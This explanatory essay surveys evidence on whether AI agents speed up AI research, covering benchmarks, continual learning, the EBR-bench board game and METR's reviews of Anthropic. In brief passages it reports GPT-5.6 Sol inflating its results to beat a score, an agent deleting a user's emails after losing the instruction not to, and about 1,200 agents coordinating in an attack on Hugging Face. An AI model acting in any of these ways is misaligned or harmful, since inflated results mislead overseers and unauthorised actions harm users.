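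In AI as Normal Technology, two members of the team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and that this could have affected their research. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them, and some of them explain the failures differently. One explanation is that an agent gets stuck on its early conclusions, even though it can think of others. If so, restarting it regularly with a clean record might help more than waiting for a more creative model. The agents could have done this themselves by handing the problem to a fresh copy, but they rarely did.

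### Why the tests disagree

People chose the general problem in all four tests, but what else they fixed in advance varied.

| Test | Problem | Measure of success | Who wrote the code | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | A precise task | A score, visible during the work | A fixed coding agent | Up to 40 GPU-hours and 120 hours overall |
| TASTE | Two finished proposals | Agreement with experts | Nobody | A single judgment |
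| InnovationEval | Any new training technique | A score, compared with SDPO's | The agent | 3,000 GPU-hours |
| Shadow evaluations | An open question | Review by an author of the original paper | The agent | Six days |

Some of the disagreement is due to when the studies were done. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are both estimated to be below the experts' level on TasteVal. Opus 5.5 came out after the shadow evaluations, and it is the only model that clearly beat the experts without the extra thinking that Opus 5 did in one version of the test. But the models' age can't explain all of the disagreement, because the newer GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 also failed to match SDPO.

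The models also competed with different amounts of human work: experts typically worked for 67 hours on TasteVal, while teams in the shadow evaluations had spent months on a question. In InnovationEval, the agents also had to improve on a strong existing method, while each TasteVal task starts from a deliberately weak one. An agent that is good at combining known techniques will improve a weak method quickly but a strong one much less.

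Having a score probably matters more than how long the work takes. TasteVal attempts lasted about two days on average, and the agents in the shadow evaluations made their worst decisions within the first day or two. Hiding the score in TasteVal seemed to halve the models' multipliers, even though the task was otherwise the same. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide both what would count as success and how to measure it.

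Letting another agent write the code seems to matter less. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do the whole job itself, its multiplier was 0.80 instead of 0.84, a difference well within the margin of error.

Giving a model a score to beat may also encourage dishonest reporting. GPT-5.6 Sol inflated its results in InnovationEval, where it had a score to beat, but honestly reported a negative finding in the shadow evaluation, where it had none. Two projects, one of each kind, are too few to establish a pattern, but the explanation is plausible because a model can only repeat a run until its score improves if there is a score.

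The results for Opus 5 suggest that research judgment is more than one skill. Opus 5 was about as good as the best experts at choosing experiments for a fixed task, but no better than guessing at choosing between proposals. TASTE is too small to rule out a moderate ability to choose between proposals. Most of the progress these tests have measured is in choosing the next experiment, but a search for a missing capability also depends on choosing the right project.

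The skill at choosing experiments that agents showed on TasteVal could shorten such a search if much of the time is spent waiting for experiments. In the earlier coding-heavy example, training runs took up a fifth of the original 15 years, and AI reduced the expected wait to 6.7 years without shortening the runs. A compute multiplier of 2.3 on the runs would reduce the wait to 5.0 years. This assumes that agents would choose experiments for the missing idea as well as they do on TasteVal's tasks. The gain may be smaller, because in InnovationEval even agents that knew about SDPO could not get its full benefit.

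Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the shadow evaluations with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, while Owen and Bye plan to expand InnovationEval. Testing Opus 5.5 would be especially useful because it would help show whether the model's skill on TasteVal carries over to open questions. If it does, the model should at least run larger experiments and return to abandoned ideas when it has days left. If the model still settles on a weak conclusion on the first day, how well an agent chooses experiments for a fixed task is a poor guide to how it will behave when nobody has told it what to measure.

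## What if the missing capability is learning from few examples?

The circularity objection is strongest if AI can't learn from a few examples and retain the lesson, because someone looking for a better learning method has only a few expensive failures to learn from. But this is also the easiest candidate capability to score.

### What a released model retains

Transformer explains that the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the human brain, records new memories quickly in patterns that barely overlap, while the neocortex changes gradually. New experience therefore rarely wipes out old knowledge. A released language model has nothing like a hippocampus. Its weights stay fixed, so anything new has to go into its context window, the text it can process at once.

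The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee writes in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”* (2026) that this window has been stuck at about a million tokens, or roughly a dozen novels, in the leading models for a couple of years. Developers try to stay well below the limit because long contexts are expensive and make models less reliable.

When the window fills up, the software summarises or deletes older text, which developers call compaction. Lee describes a woman who asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete them. Compaction dropped the instruction not to delete, and the agent began deleting her emails.

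Notes can preserve some of what compaction loses. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a more thorough way of keeping them for GPT-6 Astra in Codex. The model keeps notes from one context window to the next and can search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. OpenAI explained that repeated compaction could lose details such as why a fix had failed. Researchers especially need such details because they show what not to try next.

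Developers can still change a model's weights after its main training. One method, low-rank adaptation, takes little compute because it trains only a small set of weights added to the frozen network. According to Transformer, it works for small adjustments but not for large new skills. Companies also have reasons not to let a model learn from every conversation. Users could teach it to be racist, for example, and customers expect a model that worked yesterday to work today, as Gabe Goodhart of IBM points out in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. These reasons matter much less for an agent that a laboratory uses only for its own research, where the main obstacle is technical.

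### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Lee's argument is about knowledge that people have but can't fully explain. He gave ChatGPT nine paragraphs of an unpublished essay, and it correctly named him as the author. When he asked how, it couldn't identify any particular phrase or habit. The model had learned his style from his published work during training.

Lee argues that people gain implicit knowledge all the time, but language models gain it almost entirely in training. A scientist who runs experiments for a year develops hunches about what will work. An agent can write down the results it sees after its release, but it has "no reliable or scalable way to build implicit knowledge" from them, and it can't write down hunches it hasn't formed.

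Lee compares such an agent to a job filled by a different temporary worker every week. Each worker arrives with general training, reads the files and spends the last few hours of the week documenting what happened. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had praised agents for working this way because an agent that "is just its files" can switch to a new model and keep its memories. Lee sees this reliance on files as a reason to doubt that today's models will reach human-level intelligence. He thinks fixing the problem will require at least overhauling the software around the models, and perhaps fundamentally changing the transformer.

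The same difficulty arises with advice on research judgment. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tells junior researchers to learn more from each result than whether the experiment succeeded. An agent can predict each result, check the prediction and write down the lesson. But a person who does this has to reason through a problem the first time, remembers what she did the second time, and by the tenth avoids the problem without thinking. An agent with fixed weights still has to find the right note each time and recognise that it applies.

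Lee's argument is weaker for short projects. A model can use a pattern in its context without stating it, and it can learn an unfamiliar game very quickly, as Astra did on ARC Prize's test. It is much less clear whether a model can build on such lessons for months.

### Practice at a board game

Epoch AI built a benchmark, EBR-bench, to test whether agents get better with practice at Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes the first results, from July. The game is obscure enough that models probably didn't learn good strategies for it in training. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play the part used in the test, and may need dozens of attempts to master the game.

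The player's deck of cards serves as health, time and resources. Threats cause fatigue, which takes cards out of the deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. A good player uses as few cards as possible to deal with threats before pursuing objectives.

Agents played the game 10 or 30 times and could take notes. Only the last fifth of their games counted, so they were free to experiment in the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 games, and all scored far below an expert, who had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost an average of 2.1 cards per round to fatigue, compared with 3.5 for random play and 0.6 for an expert.

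The agents also experimented very little. Players build a deck before each game, and the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. There are 32 broad types of deck, but agents used their favourite type in at least half of their practice games, and sometimes in all of them.

To see whether poor notes were the problem, Epoch AI gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. With it, the agents completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, so the agents had trouble both working out general advice and applying it.

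Later in July, Epoch introduced a better measure of learning, which Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains:

learning score = best of two games after eight practice games − best of two games with no practice

If an agent completes 9 objectives without practice and 14 with it, its learning score is the difference, 5. An agent that completes 14 either way scores 0 because it learned nothing from practice.

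At first, the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained two or three. Epoch AI attributes these gains to better notes. In July, outside auditors had found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes.

The auditors also thought the test made learning harder than necessary, and Epoch agrees that it probably doesn't show the most that models can do. For example, GPT-5.5's score rose by 13 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, when the software compacted its context earlier.

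Astra's results are harder to interpret. In an October update, Epoch AI reported that Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch then banned the card because it wanted to measure skill at the whole game rather than the ability to find a single trick. But for a search like the one in this debate, finding a trick that every earlier model had missed may be the more relevant ability.

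In July, it was reasonable to read EBR-bench as evidence that agents couldn't learn from practice over many games. By October, they could do so to some extent, using only notes. That makes an absolute version of Lee's argument hard to defend. But the game has a fixed list of objectives, and an agent can restart it as often as the budget allows. Lessons from a year of research are probably harder to write down than lessons from ten games.

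### Making up for slow learning

An agent doesn't have to learn everything itself if others can share what they found. In the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a shared board. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* observes that some agents came to lead the others because of the information they had found and shared. Agents in a research group could use a similar board to report failed approaches, so that hundreds of others wouldn't have to try them.

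Shared notes can also carry lessons from one project to another. In February 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball described how Claude Opus 4.6 would look through his old projects before starting a new one. It might point out that a dataset had needed an unusual preparation step two months earlier.

Pooling helps less when every agent is a copy of the same model. If one copy keeps choosing the same deck in Earthborne Rangers, a hundred copies may keep choosing it too. Agents can also post to a message board only what they have noticed and can express, so the board doesn't fully answer Lee.

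Retraining is a more direct answer to him. If models gain unspoken knowledge in training, a laboratory can train the next model on records of its agents' research. The delay need not be long. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has updated its Composer model with data from users' sessions as often as every five hours.

The difficulty is knowing what to reinforce. A coding session often ends with a test that passes or fails, but a research log may end with a failed experiment and no explanation. Training on everything can also damage abilities the model already has. Together, agents already accumulate research experience far faster than any person, but this has not made them as good at whole projects as an experienced researcher.

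Slow learning may not matter if a model has enough to learn from. Patel presents this argument, then disputes it, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He estimates that models learn from examples during training about a millionth as efficiently as people do. But a company pays for the training once and then uses the model in billions of sessions. If training on millions of tasks teaches a model to learn well within a session, and its context window grows large enough to hold six months of work, the model's weights might never need to change after training.

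Patel replies that this works only for what he calls grindable skills, where a program can check the result and a developer can run thousands of attempts from the same starting point. Developers can easily repeat a coding task this way by giving each agent its own copy of the software, but they can't repeat an election, which takes months and happens once.

AI research lies between these cases. A laboratory can repeat a small training run many times, starting from an identical copy each time, but it can't do this with a run that takes a month and thousands of processors. Agents could practise on small models, but they would still have to apply what they learned to large ones. Patel doubts that skills learned on short tasks carry over well to long ones. He cites Dario Amodei's remark that models trained with short contexts may do worse when given long ones.

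People could also supply the hunches, but agents then have to use them well. In July, the strategy guide helped agents only modestly, and in InnovationEval they fell short even with the paper that explained the method. People also need to study the experiments closely, because someone who reads only an agent's summaries may learn little more than the agent wrote down.

### Twenty experiments each

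Suppose a person and an agent are both looking for a memory method that lets a language model learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Each has enough processor time for 20 experiments. An experiment takes three days. It adds one candidate method to a mid-sized model, teaches the model ten new tasks and retests it on the old ones. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The person needs two days to build each test and two more to study the result and choose what to try next. Her first idea has a 2% chance of working. After several failures, she notices that the model forgets most when a new task resembles an old one, so she looks for methods that keep similar memories apart. If lessons like this double her chance after every five failures, her last five experiments each have a 16% chance of working. Her chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵ × 0.96⁵ × 0.92⁵ × 0.84⁵, or about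 80%.

The agent builds and analyses each test in an hour or two, so it finishes all 20 in about 60 days instead of 140. Its notes keep it from repeating failed methods, but it is slower to see what the failures have in common. If its chance of success on each test starts at 2% and doubles only once, after ten failures, its chance of at least one success in the 20 tests is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ × 0.96¹⁰, or about 46%.

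| Who searches | Experiments | Days | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 20 | 140 | 80% |
| Agent, same number of experiments | 20 | 60 | 46% |
| Agent, same time | 46 | 138 | 81% |
| Agents, all experiments at once | 80 | 3 | 80% |
| Person, with agents building the tests | 20 | 100 | 80% |

The agent's slower learning is a serious disadvantage when experiments are scarce. If it can work for as long as the person does, its speed makes up for this, but it uses 2.3 times as much processor time as she does. Running every experiment at once is by far the fastest option, but then no experiment can use the results of the others, so it takes 80 of them to match her chance of success. At $50,000 each, they would cost $4 million, while hers cost $1 million.

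The person does better with agents because they save her 40 days and she still learns from every result. In the same 100 days, an agent working alone could run 33 experiments and would have a 68% chance of success.

The example may underestimate the agent, since Opus 5.5's results on TasteVal suggest that the model can choose experiments very well when a task has a clear score. But the example could also overestimate the agent. If a method must keep similar memories apart to work, and the agent never thinks of trying that, more experiments won't help.

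### How the forecasts have fared

Patel and Sutskever saw continual learning as a major obstacle, while Amodei and Douglas expected it to be easier. In June 2025, Patel gave 2032 as his median date for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, would understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would.

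In December 2025 Douglas predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning during 2026. By late November 2026 this had not happened, if "satisfying" means a model that keeps updating its weights as it works. After the Hugging Face attack, Pathways AI described continual learning as still "entirely explicit", meaning it depends on text files and the software that puts them into an agent's context. The results are often clumsy. For example, Claude's memory sometimes leads it to link a question about fruit flies to the user's job search.

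The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November preprint in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without training. Its best edit raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, so the improvements did not accumulate. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that damaged them, and nobody has independently reproduced the results.

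In another experiment, researchers at MIT had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. But some of the gain may have come from a simple fix, such as to how the small model presented its answers, and the test came with an answer key. A researcher looking for a general learning method would have to show that the model could keep learning new things without forgetting old ones.

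Douglas's forecast looks better if notes count as learning. Models began to benefit from practice on EBR-bench during the year, and Astra gained a more reliable way to use its earlier work. *Prosaic Continual Learning* had predicted that better use of notes and long contexts would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that good enough notes might replace lasting changes to the weights, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. However, a gain of five objectives in a board game is still far short of Patel's video editor.

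In June 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo answered Patel's 2032 forecast with a version of the acceleration argument. He gave a 50% chance of such AI by the end of 2028, because he expected automated coding to speed up the rest of the research. An advance that would otherwise have come in 2032 might then arrive within the same year. That would require agents to do much more than write the code. In the example of the memory method, agents that built every test instantly would shorten the person's search by less than a third, because she would still have to wait for the runs and interpret the results.

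## Has AI assistance sped up AI research, and in which directions?

Kokotajlo's forecast depends on how much AI speeds up whole research teams, which tests of agents working alone can't measure. An agent may save its user a week of programming even if it fails at a six-day project. It may also finish the project but produce more results than its user has time to read. The ideal measurement would compare a team's progress with what the same team would have achieved without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

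### What the companies count

OpenAI announced in its September report that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours still needed human help, as we would expect if AI speeds people up.

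Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development under human supervision as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which may give Claude too much credit. The share also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If people had previously spent 26% of their time on the work that Claude now leads, and now spent none, they could do at most 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much of everything else. The gain is smaller if Claude's share includes projects that nobody would have done before.

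Cunningham and colleagues collect several other measures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic's report accompanying the model) estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey of technical workers, the estimates were between 1.4 and 2. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that its researchers value the agents, but not how much they gained from using that compute.

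OpenAI also said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. This claim is harder to check, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention the contribution.

### Why more experiments need not mean more discoveries

Suppose a team can test 20 ideas a month, and each of its 20 favourites has a 5% chance of working. It makes one discovery a month on average. If AI agents let it test 200 ideas, and each of the other 180 has only a 0.5% chance of working, those add 0.9 discoveries a month. The team runs ten times as many experiments but makes only 1.9 times as many discoveries, assuming someone reads all 200 results carefully enough to notice the ones that matter.

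The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimated the work this took by interviewing two of the most active contributors and by having a model judge the effort behind each step. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR considers the figure very uncertain. The contributors said most of the time went into ideas that didn't work.

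METR then let six models start from the March 2026 record and spend up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. METR uses such results to calculate an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300.

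An agent with a horizon of $3,300 can still be very useful to someone who knows when to stop it and take over, after it has found the cheap improvements. But the agent stops helping once the problem gets hard, and a capability that thousands of researchers have failed to find is presumably past that point. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original.

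### Trials with people

The cleanest way to measure how much AI assistance helps is to assign it at random. Cunningham and colleagues cite an influential randomized trial by Becker and colleagues (2025), which found that early-2025 AI made experienced open-source developers less productive. This result is a good reason to be cautious about surveys, but AI tools have changed a great deal since then.

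METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a newer pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that adapts an existing model to a new use. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

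This compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure the speed-up over working without AI. That speed-up could be larger than 1.8, or smaller if Opus 4.6 slowed people down. METR also chose the task, and running time is an ideal measure of success. The result is good evidence that better models make people faster at optimising code, but we can't infer much from it about work in which people have to decide what to optimise.

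### Inside Anthropic

METR has also examined Anthropic's research as a whole. It began in May by reviewing Anthropic's argument that its models up to Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that argument (METR, 2026).

In September METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release. It asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR's staff had access to the model for ten business days and gave it five tasks. One was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with a limited budget. Another used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated, and tested something closer to research judgment. METR called the evaluation preliminary. METR received no payment, but Anthropic could review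 and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that the Opus 5.5 system card put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. He also summarises a larger investigation that METR published in November, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3. METR thinks AI's work on AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

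Anthropic found that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. That finding is compatible with the pace having doubled overall. If it has doubled, and AI is responsible for somewhat more than half of the increase, then AI alone has raised it to a little over 1.5 times the old pace. More staff and computing power could account for the rest. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reads the evidence less cautiously and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

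| Measure | Factor | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer | About 8 | 2024 |
| Staff's estimate of their own productivity | About 4 | Working without Claude |
| Anthropic's pace of progress on the ECI | About 2 | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Part of that pace due to AI | Probably over 1.5 | The same period |

The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but the gains shrink as the measures get closer to a finished model. We would expect this from Amdahl's law if AI helps much more with code than with the rest of the work. Anyone judging by the eightfold rise in code alone would greatly overestimate how much sooner discoveries will come.

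Outsiders can't check the most important step in METR's reasoning, which is attributing the acceleration to AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz says METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers trying to judge whether ideas, processors or people now limit the work would most want to see that analysis.

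The result also depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. These recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. They also make it harder to argue, as one could from public models alone, that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Wishful thinking probably doesn't explain the result, because it surprised METR's own staff, who had not expected a substantial acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A separate METR update on publicly available models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

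If the search for a missing capability had sped up by the same factor, a 15-year wait would shrink to 10 years with a 1.5x speedup and to 7.5 years with a 2x speedup. But the ECI measures how well models do on existing benchmarks, and a company can raise it quickly without getting closer to a new kind of method.

### Does the feedback sustain itself?

A faster pace of research produces better models, which may speed up research again. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep AI progress accelerating even if the number of researchers and processors stayed the same. In their model, three quantities have to multiply to more than 1:

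*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

The return to research, *r*, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a model needs less training compute to reach a given ability. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1. *c* is how much the ECI responds to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at 6.5, assuming that better algorithms raise the index as much as an equivalent increase in training compute does. *e* is the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

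To estimate the actual gain, they take the staff's fourfold estimate at face value. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required productivity to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points. The real gain was probably below 9% per point, because people overrate their own productivity and labour is only one of the things research needs.

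The estimate is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest point may have been worth more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They published in September, before METR's larger investigation. Its result doesn't contradict theirs, because the pace of research can double and then stay constant without self-sustaining acceleration.

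Their distinction between narrow and broad capabilities matters more for the missing capability. Narrow capabilities are those that help improve algorithms, especially where results are easy to check. Broad capabilities are what AI needs for most other valuable work. The condition above involves only narrow capabilities, so AI could get better and better at making AI more efficient, with each improvement leading to the next, while broad capabilities improved much more slowly.

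Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that agents will make concrete progress on benchmarks yet stay less effective at major breakthroughs, such as methods that let models learn efficiently in new surroundings. Their view is close to the critics', although it comes from a model of acceleration. But they also suggest that a system optimizing only for a benchmark score might come across an algorithm that learns from very few examples and updates its weights while in use. DiscoRL found new kinds of prediction in much the same way. Whether this happens depends a good deal on which benchmarks people choose, because one that rewards faster training is much less likely to lead to such an algorithm than one that rewards learning and remembering.

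### What happens after a breakthrough

Successful methods also attract researchers. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, using 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They worry that a breakthrough draws so many people to the winning method that the field loses the variety of approaches it needs for the next breakthrough.

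They picked out the ten most distinctive words in each abstract and counted how many papers shared each word in a given year. They then calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. With the counts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ in ascending order, it is:

*G* = 2(1*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + … + *nx*ₙ) / (*n* × total) − (*n* + 1)/*n*

If four keywords appear in 25 papers each, *G* is 0. If one appears in 70 papers and the others in 10 each, *G* is 0.45. For computer science as a whole, *G* stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and then rose to 0.33 by 2025. Citations also became more concentrated.

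Lu and colleagues tracked ideas over time by treating each noun as an idea. They counted a noun once it had appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and stopped counting it after three years below that standard. New nouns became more common after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer, then less common as each wave aged. For each wave, they also fitted a curve in which the number of nouns still counted would level off at a ceiling. The number later dropped below that ceiling, slightly in the AlexNet wave and severely in the transformer wave. In the current wave of large language models, the number has started to bend downward early, though they acknowledge that there are too few years of data to be sure. They found a similar cycle in structural biology, including after AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

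*Study of 7.2 million papers*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), points out that nouns are a crude measure of ideas. Researchers can describe a new method in old words, such as "attention" for the mechanism at the centre of the transformer, and a fashionable term can spread without any discovery behind it. Lu and colleagues got similar results with phrases and with different software for finding nouns, but that only confirms that the vocabulary changed.

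The cause is also uncertain. Computing power, investment and commercial demand all grew along with research on transformers, so the study can't isolate the effect of the breakthrough. Part of the concentration may reflect the growth of AI within computer science, from 40% of papers in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. When one field grows that much, its vocabulary takes up more of the total, even if the field is as varied as before. In fact, AI gained more new nouns and lost fewer than the other fields did. Researchers who changed fields moved into AI 54% of the time, but this is less striking given that there were only three fields to choose from (AI, systems and theory). The study also leaves out unpublished work at companies, where much of today's AI research happens.

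The main limitation is that Lu and colleagues did not study AI assistance. The narrowing they describe began in 2017, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, appeared only in February 2025. Their study suggests that people may crowd around a successful method without any help from AI. If AI then makes that method easier to work on, it could strengthen this tendency. One paper they cite, by Hao and colleagues (2026), bears more directly on AI assistance. Its title gives the finding that AI tools "expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus".

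### Cheaper trials for unusual ideas

The natural reply is that when experiments take fewer resources, unusual ideas benefit most, because they usually fail and each failure wastes less.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because a team compares an unusual idea with its other options as well as with doing nothing. Suppose every trial takes ten weeks of work. An improvement to the current method works half the time and is worth 30 weeks of work when it does, so its average value is 15 weeks. An unusual idea works one time in a hundred and is worth 500 weeks when it does, so its average value is 5 weeks. Agents then reduce the work for every trial to two weeks.

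| | Average return | Net gain at 10 weeks per trial | Net gain at 2 weeks per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the current method | 15 weeks | 5 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Try an unusual idea | 5 weeks | −5 weeks | 3 weeks |

The unusual idea is now worth trying, as the reply predicts, but the ordinary improvement is still worth more. A team that is short of processors or of time to read results will therefore keep choosing improvements until the good ones run out or somebody sets aside resources for the unusual idea. AI might help the search indirectly by speeding up work on current methods, which could exhaust the good improvements sooner.

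The numbers would be less favourable if agents were worse at unfamiliar work. The current method has years of published code, and agents are best at combining and tuning existing work. If they shortened an unusual trial only from ten weeks to five, the idea in the example would barely be worth the time. Duplicated ideas are also a problem, since running a thousand quick trials of the same variation explores very little.

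More varied ideas seem to help agents. Researchers at Meta studied agents that compete in machine-learning contests and found that the better agents tended to propose more varied approaches. When the researchers changed how varied an agent's ideas were, it did better with more variety. These contests have a scorer and reward known methods, so the experiment doesn't show that varied agents would find a new kind of method. But it suggests that the sameness of agents' ideas hurts their performance even on ordinary tasks, which gives companies a commercial reason to fix it.

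An unusual idea that at first performs worse than well-refined methods also needs reviewers who recognize its promise, and reviewers are unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues recall that when the NeurIPS conference gave the same papers to two separate committees, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Lu and colleagues found that reviewers' confidence in their judgments fell from 3.9 to 2.9 out of 5 between 2017 and 2025. If agents make papers easier to write, reviewers will have even less time for each unusual paper.

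So far, the measured gains are mostly in faster code, cheaper training and higher benchmark scores, all of which improve current methods, partly because those are the things people measure. Cunningham and colleagues suggest recording which kinds of algorithm get the biggest boost from AI. A laboratory could also test whether cheaper experiments lead to more exploration by recording what share of its experiments depart from the current method, and whether that share rises as agents make each experiment cheaper. A rising share would be better evidence that AI was helping people look for something different than any count of code would be.
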